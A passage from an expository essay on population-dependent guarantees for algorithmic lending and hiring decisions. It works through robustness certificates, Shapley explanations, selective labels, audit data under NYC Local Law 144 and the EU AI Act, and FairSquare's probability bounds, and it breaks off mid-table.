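where x comes from the population and n from the noise. Suppose the error in a credit score is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 points. It then changes the decision for about 2.4% of applicants when the mean score is 650 and 3.9% when it is 610. These are a quarter of the worst-case figures. An applicant right at the cutoff has a one in two chance of getting the wrong decision, and the chance falls steadily to zero for applicants 10 points away.

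The noise distribution also determines who gains and who loses. If errors only raise scores, by 0 to 10 points, about 2.3% of applicants in the first population get loans that their true scores don't merit, and nobody loses a loan.

Morettin and colleagues use this kind of one-sided noise because they assume people tend to overstate their merits. Their small neural network predicts whether someone earns more than $35,000 from hours worked, hourly wage and years of experience. The noise adds at most 15 years of experience, with small exaggerations more likely than large ones. They trained one network on simulated people among whom women earned lower hourly wages, and another on people without that gap. The first network was more robust to exaggerated experience, but it also moved sharply away from demographic parity during training, although gender was never an input. Both the network and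 the population differed between the two cases, so their effects can't be separated, but the comparison shows that a network can score well on robustness and badly on fairness.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a bound that keeps the distributions of examples and noise separate. Suppose a share c of the population has certificates, each guaranteeing that the model will pass a test with probability at least 1 − φ under random noise. Then a random example with random noise passes with probability at least (1 − φ) × c. With c at 90% and φ at 1%, that is about 89%. The paper also subtracts a margin from c to account for estimating it from a limited number of examples. The bound assumes that the noise is independent of the example. Credit files might violate this if people with short credit histories have larger errors and also tend to score near the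 cutoff.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also be a tool for producing worst-case certificates. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm mathematical footing, one takes any classifier f, adds random noise to the input many times, and returns the answer that f gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If there are two possible answers and f gives the winning one with probability p, then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a radius of

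r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5.

When the input moves by a distance δ, the cloud of noisy inputs moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the winning answer can't lose all its probability p. Cohen and colleagues prove that p falls most when f has a straight boundary at right angles to the movement. In that case p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Since no classifier does worse, the certificate is valid regardless of how f works internally.

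In the credit example, if an applicant has a score of 615 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the noisy score is above 600 with probability 93.3%. The certified radius is therefore 10 × 1.5 = 15 points, exactly the distance to the cutoff. Smoothing leaves a simple cutoff like this one unchanged, but it is useful for large neural networks, whose decision boundaries are too complicated to analyse directly.

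The lender chooses this noise, and the resulting certificate covers every error within the radius, whether random or deliberate. It still doesn't depend on the population. The certificate is not quite certain, because the software estimates p from samples. In the 2019 experiments, each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The sampling also takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues had to run their ImageNet classifier 2,000 times per image. They propose a test that needs only one run to decide whether to issue a certificate, plus 50 to choose the label. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 56% of the images, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

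In exchange, users give up the guarantee for each individual input. The test that needs less computation guarantees only that, on average over the population, at most 5% of inputs are certified even though a perturbation has changed their label. In the ImageNet experiment, the figure was 2.3%. Zargarbashi and colleagues set the test's strictness using a few hundred examples from the population, so the certificate depends on that population.

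An average like this can hide false certificates concentrated in one group. If women are a fifth of applicants, a false-certificate rate of 25% for women and zero for men meets the 5% limit. The limit also applies to all inputs rather than to certified ones, so if 56% of inputs receive certificates, up to 9% of those certificates could be false. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input, class or subgroup, and is sensitive to distribution shift. It suggests recalibrating the test on recent inputs after a shift.

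### Robustness is different from accuracy in a new setting

A system that is robust in either sense may still become inaccurate when it moves to a new population. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) helps to explain why. It argues that maximising robustness amounts to maximising correctness in a population that has been "melted", or blurred by small perturbations. But blurring changes a population only a little. Random errors of up to 10 points raise the standard deviation of credit scores from 50 to about 50.3 and leave the mean at 650. They don't produce a population whose mean is 610, or one in which people with the same scores default more often.

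*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) provides experimental evidence of the same limitation. It reports that models certified by randomized smoothing failed on corrupted test images of the kind they might be given in deployment. A certificate for a corrupted image is still valid, but fewer images may receive one, and more of the certified labels may be wrong.

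### Dividing the credit for a decision

Explanations of decisions also depend on the population, though often less visibly. Applicants may want to know how much each fact about them contributed to the lender's decision. One of the most popular measures of this is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here, the members are the applicant's features, and the earnings are the difference between the decision for this applicant and the average decision.

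Imagine that the lender learns the applicant's features one at a time, in random order. Let v(S) be the decision it should expect when it knows only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is the set of features that came before i. In other words, a feature's credit is the average change in the expected decision when the lender learns it.

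*The Explanation Game* (2019) lists four conditions that Shapley values satisfy. A feature that never changes v gets no credit, and features that always change v by the same amount get equal credit. The credits add up to the total. If v is a weighted sum of two other functions, the credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. Only Shapley values meet all four conditions, and people often cite this as a reason to use them. But *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the theorem takes v as given. To calculate v(S) for a decision rule, someone has to choose how to fill in the features outside S, and different choices give different credits.

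*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with a rule that uses only the first of two features, f = x₁. In lending terms, x₁ could record whether an applicant is above the income line and x₂ whether the applicant owns a home. Suppose that half of applicants are above the line, all of them own homes, and nobody below it does. An applicant with both features, (1, 1), gets a loan, which is a decision of 1. The average decision is 0.5, so the remaining 0.5 is the credit to divide between the two features.

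A missing feature can be filled in from the conditional distribution, using only people who share the known features. Anyone who owns a home is above the income line, so learning that an applicant owns a home raises the expected decision from 0.5 to 1. The missing feature can also be drawn from the whole population, independently of the known features. Learning that the applicant owns a home then leaves the expected decision at 0.5, because half of all applicants are above the line.

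| | Conditional | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected decision, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected decision, only income known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected decision, only home known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected decision, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for income | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit for home | 0.25 | 0 |

Under conditional filling, whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.5, so each gets 0.25 on average. These credits depend on how strongly the features are correlated. If only 80% of homeowners were above the line, and half of all applicants were still above it, home ownership would get 0.15 and income 0.35, although the rule and the applicant had not changed.

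Independent filling ignores that relationship, but its results still depend on the population. Under the income-line rule, an approved applicant's income gets a credit of one minus the overall approval rate. The credit is 0.40 in city A. In city B, where equal numbers of men and women apply and the overall approval rate is 51%, it is 0.49. If the lender compares an approved woman in city B only with other women there, her income gets a credit of 0.58. A lender that publishes Shapley values should therefore say which people it used as the background.

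### Which way of filling in is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling on causal grounds. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the values entered into the software. An applicant's income and home ownership may influence each other or share a cause, but an operator can change one entry without changing the others, and only the entries affect the output. To find out what an entry does, one should therefore set it and let the others vary as they normally would, without adjusting them to match. The creators of SHAP, a widely used package for computing Shapley values, justified it with conditional filling and used independent filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is correct and the justification is wrong, so they warn against trying to bring the approximation closer to conditional filling.

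Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional filling because it can give credit to features that the rule never uses. They trained a model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three, but conditional filling also gave credit to the other seven. On detailed data, the method can also give all features equal credit whatever the rule does. This happens when nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's exact values, because any single feature then identifies the applicant and reveals the decision.

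They worry in particular about fairness audits, where an auditor could wrongly conclude that a rule uses a prohibited feature. In city B, when an auditor explains the approval of a woman above the income line, conditional filling gives her gender a credit of −0.045 and her income 0.535. The gender credit is negative because learning that an applicant is a woman lowers the expected decision from 0.51 to 0.42, even though the rule doesn't use gender. Independent filling gives gender zero credit in both cities, and conditional filling does the same in city A.

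Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) suggest in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the same behaviour could be useful, because conditional filling can reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature. They note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can do so too. An auditor could also compute credit under both independent and conditional filling. Non-zero credit for gender under independent filling proves that the rule uses gender. If gender gets credit only under conditional filling, the credit comes from correlations in the population.

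Independent filling has its own weakness, because it can test the rule on people who don't exist. In the example with x₁ and x₂, it includes homeowners below the income line, although there are none. Suppose a second lender approves homeowners and ignores income. In this population, the two lenders would make the same decision about every applicant, so no record of their decisions could distinguish the two rules. Conditional filling gives each feature 0.25 under both rules, but independent filling gives all the credit to income for the first lender and all of it to home ownership for the second.

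Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular model works should be "true to the model" and fill in independently, while someone who uses a model to learn about the world should be "true to the data" and fill in conditionally.

They tested the first case on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's credit under independent filling is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average. The test also measured only the model's predictions, so it doesn't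 show that applicants who followed the advice would become more likely to repay.

For the second case, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional filling found more of the 40 because the model had often used only one gene from a correlated group. Independent filling improved when they trained a different kind of model that spreads its weight over correlated genes.

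*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way of filling in, which accounts for how features affect one another. Home ownership would get credit for an indirect effect on the decision if it raised people's incomes, but not if income enabled people to buy homes and owning one had no effect on income. This comes closer to what applicants want to know when they ask what to change, but it requires causal knowledge that the lender may not have. Fairness research has not settled the choice between the two older versions either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests its method for inspecting equal treatment with both versions on US census data.

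Sundararajan and Najmi suggest avoiding the distribution by comparing the applicant with a single reference person, the baseline. They mention a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. The lender could choose a baseline of the same age, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. The explanation then doesn't depend on the population, but the lender must justify its choice of baseline.

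### Sufficient explanations

A lender can explain a decision by giving the applicant a short list of facts that guarantee it, rather than by scoring how much each fact contributed. Suppose the lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: an income above the line, no missed payments, and five years in the current job. For an applicant who meets all three, any two are a sufficient explanation in every population, because the third can't change the decision.

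A shorter explanation may be enough if it only has to settle the decision with high probability. Suppose that among people above the income line, 80% have no missed payments and, independently, 80% have been in their job for five years. Then 96% of people above the line meet at least one of the other conditions, so income alone settles the decision with 96% probability. If both shares are 50%, that probability falls to 75%. A lender that requires 95% certainty could cite income alone in the first population but would need two facts in the second.

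Van den Broeck (2019), in *Reasoning about Missing Data in Machine Learning*, defines a sufficient explanation slightly differently, as the smallest set of features that keeps the expected classification the same, chosen from those whose removal would make the classifier less confident. The expected classification is the average of the classifier's output over all possible values of the other features, weighted by how likely those values are given the known features.

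However, an average can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and that among people with certain known features, 60% score 0.9 and 40% score 0.4. Their average score of 0.7 counts as approval, but the lender would refuse 40% of them. Khosravi (2023), in *Applications of Probabilistic Reasoning in Trustworthy AI*, therefore also considers the probability that the decision stays the same, and uses expected predictions to put a lower limit on it. With scores between 0 and 1 and a cutoff of 0.5, an average of 0.7 guarantees only that at least 40% of people are approved. The average would have to reach 0.975 to guarantee 95%.

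Because these explanations use conditional filling, they can also include features that the rule ignores. In the population where everyone above the income line owns a home, "you own a home" predicts the decision with certainty even though the lender looks only at income. This explanation is accurate for current applicants, but someone below the line who bought a home to qualify would still be refused.

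The same averages can show how a decision depends on what applicants choose to disclose. Van den Broeck describes a fairness condition that compares a decision with what it would have been if the applicant had not revealed their gender. Whatever else the lender knows, learning a sensitive feature must never change the expected decision by more than a small amount δ. If δ is 0.05, the income-line rule meets this condition in city A but not in city B, where learning only that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected chance of approval by nine percentage points.

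## Deciding which population the guarantee is about

A lender that offers a guarantee has to say which people the guarantee covers. The choice depends on whose treatment the guarantee is supposed to describe and on which people the lender has usable records for.

### Residents, applicants or borrowers

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women live in city B, and half of each group has an income above the lender's line. Of the men, 300 above the line and 200 below it apply for loans. Of the women, 210 above the line and 290 below it apply. These applicants are the 500 men and 500 women from the earlier example, and the impact ratio among them is 0.70. If the lender applied its rule to every resident instead, it would approve 50% of each group, and the ratio would be 1.0. Among the people who get loans, 90% of men and 90% of women repay, so the same rule also satisfies predictive parity.

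Applicants are the right population for assessing how the lender treats the people who come to it, but not always for judging whether women have equal access to credit. If the lender in city A advertises mainly to men, and 500 men and 250 women apply, it can approve 60% of each group and report an impact ratio of 1.0 while men receive twice as many loans.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits cover only applicants. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. An employer needs no audit to use software for searching a bank of résumés or deciding whom to invite to apply. That software could invite far more men than women without changing the ratio the employer has to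 publish.

### The reference class problem

Every applicant belongs to many groups at once. An applicant in city B might be a self-employed woman with an income above the line. About 73% of female applicants in the city would repay, as would 90% of applicants above the line. Suppose the rate for self-employed applicants is 65%. If the records include no other self-employed woman above the line, they contain no repayment rate for people like her in all three respects, and they don't show which of the three group rates is her own chance of repaying.

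Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Choosing the narrowest group the person belongs to doesn't solve it, because narrower groups have fewer records, and a group containing only that person has no useful ones. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability meant to guide belief or action, so a lender can't avoid it by redefining what its risk scores mean.

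Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, bases the objection to calibration described earlier on this problem. For any imperfect model, one can group together the people it is wrong about, and the scores will not be calibrated for that group. Such a group is artificial, but the same thing can happen with ordinary groups. Suppose equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women apply to a lender, which approves 80% of the young men and older women and 40% of the older men and young women. The approval rate is 60% for men, women, the young and the old, so the lender passes tests by gender and by age even though a young woman is half as likely to get a loan as a young man.

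A fairness guarantee for a group therefore doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any one member. If the lender refuses a woman a loan, she can't conclude from an impact ratio of 1.0 that the lender treated her fairly, and the lender can't use the ratio to answer her complaint.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that the problem is less serious for models that score thousands of people. Suppose two models fit the records equally well, but the first gives a group of 1,000 applicants an average score of 0.8 and the second gives the same group an average of 0.6. Those applicants are themselves a reference class, so their repayment rate can be used to check both models. If 78% repay, the second model is clearly wrong about them and its makers can correct it. If 70% repay, both models need correcting. Repeating the procedure leaves two models that give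 similar scores to nearly everyone, so two equally well-justified models can't disagree widely about a large share of the population. They can still disagree about one woman, and Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics can't resolve her case. The procedure also requires knowing how many of the 1,000 people repaid, which a lender knows only if it gave them loans.

### Outcomes known only for borrowers

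This gap in the records, known as the selective labels problem, can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications that LendingClub received in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications, so the outcome is known for only 14% of the applications. The base rate of repayment could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 98%, if all of them would have. The loan amount also means different things for the two groups. For rejected applications it is the sum the person asked for, but for issued loans it may be a smaller sum that LendingClub's credit department settled on.

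*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies fairness measures that depend on these missing outcomes. The easiest way to compute them, which the paper calls naive, is to use only data on the people the lender approved. In the loan example, this method gives a true positive rate of 100% for both men and women, because the data include nobody the lender refused.

Reporting a range for the true positive rate is more honest. In city B, 270 of the 300 approved men and 189 of the 210 approved women repay, but the lender doesn't know how many of the 200 men and 290 women it refused would have repaid. The true positive rate could be anywhere from 57% to 100% for men and from 39% to 100% for women, so the lender can't tell from the data whether equalized odds holds. If we assume that the refused men and the refused women would have repaid at the same rate, then the true positive rate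 is lower for women at any repayment rate above zero, because the lender refused more of them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops ranges of this kind for judging whether an algorithm is as accurate and fair as it could be. The method requires making the same assumptions about the missing outcomes when measuring the algorithm's errors and when working out which errors other algorithms could achieve. According to the paper, accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may look best where mistakes matter most, as when a court denies bail to people who would not have reoffended.

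Lenders often try to estimate whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, which they call reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank's records of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The bank had turned down the people it considered most likely to default, so the accepted applicants are a poor guide to the rest. An earlier analysis, which the paper's author helped write, corrected for this, but the paper concludes that the data do not determine the correction. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants could be anything from 2% to 61%. A lender could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept extra defaults.

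*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* allows for the view that a person who never received a loan has no repayment outcome, not even an unobserved one. On that view, "women who would repay" describes a hypothetical group, and a guarantee of equalized odds depends on what one assumes would have happened if people who didn't get loans had received them.

### Missing group membership

An auditor comparing men and women also needs to know each applicant's sex. Tomar (2025) notes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions that run audits lack complete information about race or sex because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent.

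It is possible to calculate how much the gaps could matter. Suppose a lender knows the gender of 400 men and 400 women and approved 240 people in each group, or 60%. Another 100 applicants did not state their gender. If all 100 were women and the lender refused them, the approval rate for women would be 240/500, or 48%, and the impact ratio would be 0.80. If all 100 were women and the lender approved them, the rate would be 340/500, or 68%. In general, with x people whose group is unknown,

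approved women / (women + x) ≤ approval rate for women ≤ (approved women + x) / (women + x)

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the audits that New York's law produced, applies this formula to the published results. It also recommends that auditors report the selection rate among people whose group is unknown, since this can narrow the range. If the lender approved 60 of the 100 people, the impact ratio can't be lower than 0.84, and it would be that low only if all 40 people refused were women and all 60 approved were men.

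Missing labels may also change what an auditor recommends. Using US census data, Tomar simulated audits that compared five ways of training a model and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning an audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%, partly because the new seed also drew a different sample of people. Audit recommendations may therefore be unstable even when the data are complete. The experiment doesn't show that missing labels are harmless, because Tomar hid them only from the models and always used the full set to measure the gaps between groups.

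### Recorded outcomes that are biased

A complete record can still measure the wrong thing. Developers of tools that predict reoffending usually train them on re-arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch and catch. A lender has a similar problem if it trains software on past judgements of creditworthiness by loan officers who underrated women.

One response, used in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020), is to treat each recorded label as a noisy version of a hidden fair one. Suppose the officers rated 60% of men and 48% of women as creditworthy. Assume that the true figure is 60% in both groups, that the officers were right about men, and that they never rated a woman as creditworthy when she wasn't. They must then have rated one in five creditworthy women as not creditworthy, since 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Out of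 every 100 women, they rated 52 as not creditworthy, and 12 of those 52 were creditworthy.

The full method allows errors in both directions and in both groups, and estimates how common they are from the data. It relies on two main assumptions:

- The fair label is equally common in each group. Decisions that follow it therefore satisfy demographic parity automatically.
- The chance of an error depends only on a person's group and fair label. The officers were, for example, as likely to underrate a creditworthy woman with a high income as one with a low income.

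Choi and colleagues need the second assumption because the fair label never appears in the data. Without it, a model could fit the records perfectly with a "fair" label unrelated to anyone's income or debts. The first assumption is harder to defend. If women in the area had lower incomes and were less able to repay, officers who made no mistakes would also have rated 60% of men and 48% of women as creditworthy. A lender that wrongly blamed the officers would then lend to women who go on to default. Choi and colleagues recovered the fair labels in simulated data that fitted their assumptions. In real data, nobody knows the fair labels, so they could check only how well the model fitted the records and predicted the recorded labels.

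*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) has the user state the bias explicitly as a short program in ProbLog, a language that attaches probabilities to logical rules. In one example, the stated bias is that lenders reject 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay. During training, a neural network estimates an applicant's chance of being able to repay, and the program converts this into the chance that the record shows an approval. An estimate of 0.90 for someone in a poor neighbourhood becomes 0.81. Training adjusts the network until the converted figures match the records. The lender then discards the program and uses the network's own estimates. Unlike Choi and colleagues' method, this one doesn't have to assume that the groups are equally creditworthy, so it can remove the stated bias and leave a real difference between them in place.

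The user has to know how common the bias is, or estimate it from a small set of cases with both biased and correct labels. The method can't reliably learn the bias rate and the network together, because many combinations of the two fit the records equally well and some of them are biased. In simulations with a true bias rate of 30%, results were best when the user assumed 30%, though small errors in the assumed rate did little harm.

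Adriaensen and colleagues also tested the method on records of 856 students. The records include real exam results and guesses about who would pass, made by people whom researchers had primed to underrate male students. The experimenters trained the network on the guesses and assumed that the bias rates were known. The network predicted the real results better than other fairness methods did. When the experimenters scored every method against the biased guesses, the other methods appeared better, so an auditor who had only those guesses would have chosen the wrong method.

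Some bias is in people's circumstances, not just in the records. Discrimination can lower a group's incomes, which can cause its members to default more often. Adriaensen and colleagues show how to predict what would happen in a world without that discrimination. A lender might use such predictions to give people opportunities they had been denied, but its guarantee would then describe a hypothetical population rather than the real one that receives its loans.

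### Data sets and public population models

A firm's own records have many gaps, so a regulator might prefer to supply the population model itself, as in the census-based public model that Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed.

The proposal has several advantages. All firms would face the same test, so their results would be comparable. A new firm with no records could take it before making any decisions, and applicants would not have to reveal their race or gender. Firms also could not improve their results by choosing convenient data.

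The main objection is that a wrong model of the population gives false guarantees. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that uses one yes-or-no feature. Members of the first group score 0.8 if they have the feature and 0.3 if they don't, while members of the second group score 0.7 if they have it and 0.4 if they don't. If the model assumes that half of each group has the feature, both groups average 0.55, which satisfies demographic parity. In the data, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second have the feature, so the actual averages are 0.65 and 0.52.

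Census data would make such errors likely for a lender. A census describes residents, and in city B the impact ratio is 1.0 for residents but 0.70 for applicants. The census also doesn't record missed payments or who would repay a loan, so the agency couldn't use it alone to test equalized odds or predictive parity. A single national model would average over the local differences in proxies that Choi describes. Firms might also adjust their software until it passed on the published model, without improving how it treats their own applicants.

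A public model therefore seems more useful as an additional test than as a replacement for data on a firm's applicants. In city B, a regulator who saw both results would learn that the gap in approvals comes from who applies, and could ask why so few women with high incomes apply.

### What New York accepts as evidence

Local Law 144 gives employers a good deal of freedom in choosing the data for an audit. Audits normally use historical data from real use of the tool. An employer may also use data pooled from several employers, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, as long as it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that do not come from real use. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no requirements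 for test data and no standard of statistical significance, though the published summary must explain where the data came from. Auditors may not guess applicants' race or sex from other information, and they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the remaining 9%.

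Some of the test data had little to do with any population. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. An audit of random scores measures the generator, so it would give much the same result for a fair tool and an unfair one.

Pooling creates a less obvious problem. If 500 men and 500 women apply in each of the two cities, the pooled approval rates are 60% for men and 51% for women. The impact ratio is 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. A lender that operated only in city B could publish this pooled ratio even though its own is 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted. Several companies using tools from the vendor HireVue published some identical figures, probably from the same analysis.

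Pooled audits also don't reflect how employers use the tools. For software that scores candidates, the law requires auditors to report the share of each group that scores above the median of the sample. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a very different impact ratio.

Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits, and several audits lacked it for far more people than they had it for. Most of the impact ratios that auditors reported were above 0.8. But where the number of people with missing information was available, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all of those people belonged to the group in question. If they were instead divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share falls to 28%, which is still large enough to make many of the published ratios unreliable.

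Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action after a poor result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when their study appeared in 2025.

### Representative data in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring that the tested population match the deployment population. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as of July 27, 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments.

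Paragraph 3 requires data sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people the developer intends the system to be used on. A combination of data sets may meet these requirements even if no single one does. Paragraph 4 adds that, as far as the intended purpose requires, the data must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate.

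Under these rules, a developer could hardly justify testing a loan system only on city A if it intended the system for city B. Random scores would also be very hard to defend. But the article gives no number or test for when data are representative enough. It also refers to the developer's intended use, which may differ from how customers actually use the system. The choice between residents and applicants remains open to argument too.

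These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

### When the audited firm picks the sample

A firm that fails a fairness test on its full records may be able to pass by giving the auditor a selected part of them. Suppose a large lender has the approval rates of city B, 60% for men and 42% for women, and gives an auditor the records of 100 men and 100 women. A typical sample would include 42 approved women. If the lender includes 48 instead, the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80. A random sample would contain 48 or more approved women about one time in eight, so the auditor has little reason for suspicion. With 1,000 women, the lender would have to include 480 approved women instead of the typical 420, and a random sample would almost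 never contain that many.

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) study how far a dishonest firm could manipulate the data it gives an auditor. In their set-up, the firm hands over a tenth or a fifth of its records, and a regulator with access to all of them checks whether the sample is representative. The firm finds the smallest change to the data that would produce a good impact ratio, then draws samples from the altered data until one passes the regulator's statistical tests.

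In three of the seven data sets, the firm could reach a ratio of 0.8 without failing any of seven tests. Two of these had true ratios just below 0.7, so only small changes were needed. The third had a true ratio of 0.35, but so few of its records had a positive outcome that altering a handful was enough. In the other four, the firm could not reach 0.8 without failing a test, though it could often improve its ratio somewhat. Larger samples made cheating harder, and combining different kinds of test helped because each missed some manipulations that others caught.

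The regulator's tests compare the sample with the firm's own records, so they can't show whether those records represent the people the system will serve. A lender that operates in both cities could submit a random sample of its records from city A and pass. New York's guidance allows an employer to limit its historical data to one region or period, as long as the audit includes the reason. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors restrict the firm's choice of sample and, where possible, keep access to the full data or the right to request more.

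## Proving or estimating the property for that population

Once a lender has chosen a fairness measure and a population, it must check whether its rule meets the measure for that population. If the lender has an explicit model of the population, a computer can sometimes prove limits on each group's approval rate. If it can only run the rule on people, real or simulated, it can take a random sample and calculate how far the sample's result is likely to be from the population's true value. It can also describe the population with a kind of model that lets a computer calculate many averages exactly and quickly.

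### Turning a hiring rate into a volume

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) describes FairSquare, a tool that tries to prove or disprove claims about group rates. It needs the decision program's code and a population model. In the earlier hiring example, the program hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college ranking is above −5. For each imaginary applicant, the population model draws a college ranking (mean 25, standard deviation 10), years of experience (mean 10, standard deviation 5) and a number for ethnicity (mean 0, standard deviation 10). The protected group is the roughly 16% of applicants whose ethnicity number is above 10, and the model adds 5 to their college rankings.

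All the randomness is in the three draws, so every possible applicant is a point in three-dimensional space. The points that lead to a hire form a region, and the chance of a hire is the volume of that region, with each part weighted by how likely the draws are to land there.

Weighted volumes are hard to compute for regions with slanted edges, and this region has one because the second test compares two features. Boxes are easy, because the draws are independent and the chance of landing in a box is the product of the chances for its sides. FairSquare therefore packs boxes into the region without letting them overlap. Their total probability can't exceed the true hiring rate, so it is a lower bound. Packing boxes into the region of refused applicants gives an upper bound in the same way. These eight boxes, for applicants outside the protected group, show how it works:

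| College ranking | Years of experience | Decision | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or lower | any | hire | 2.3% |
| 5 to 15 | over 10 | hire | 6.8% |
| 15 to 20 | over 15 | hire | 2.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | hire | 1.5% |
| over 25 | under 20 | refuse | 48.9% |
| 15 to 25 | under 10 | refuse | 17.1% |
| 20 to 25 | 10 to 15 | refuse | 6.5% |
| 10 to 15 | under 5 | refuse | 1.5% |

The program hires everyone in the first four boxes, so it hires at least 13% of the group. It refuses everyone in the last four, which hold 74% of the group, so it hires at most 26%. The true rate is 18.6%, and using more boxes would narrow the range.

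FairSquare finds its boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It uses the solver to find the edges of a box in which every applicant gets the same decision, adds the box's probability to the total, and then searches for another box that doesn't overlap the earlier ones. Because an undirected search might return boxes that are tiny or contain hardly any applicants, FairSquare gives the solver a rough staircase version of each bell curve, which steers the search towards well-populated boxes. A poor staircase slows the search but can't make the bounds wrong, because FairSquare calculates each box's probability from the real curve. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that the boxes also serve as a certificate. An outsider can check that each one lies in the right region and add up the probabilities without trusting the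 tool.

FairSquare can often stop long before it knows the exact rates. If the boxes show that the employer hires at most 12% of the protected group and at least 16% of everyone else, the impact ratio can't be above 0.75, which disproves a claim that it is at least 0.8. The search takes longer when the true ratio is close to the threshold, and it may never finish if the two are equal.

### How one assumption changes the verdict

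This example is simple enough to check by hand. For applicants outside the protected group, experience minus ranking follows a bell curve with mean −15 and standard deviation √(10² + 5²), or 11.18. If the population model adds k places to the rankings of the protected group, the mean for that group is −15 − k, and

hiring rate ≈ 1 − Φ((10 + k)/11.18)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The formula ignores the rule about top-five colleges, which adds only about 0.02 percentage points because almost everyone from those colleges passes the second test anyway.

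With k = 5, the formula reproduces the earlier impact ratio of 0.48. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the protected group needs a hiring rate of 14.9%. That requires (10 + k)/11.18 to equal 1.043, so k must be 1.66.

| Places added to the protected group's rankings | Hiring rate of the protected group | Impact ratio |
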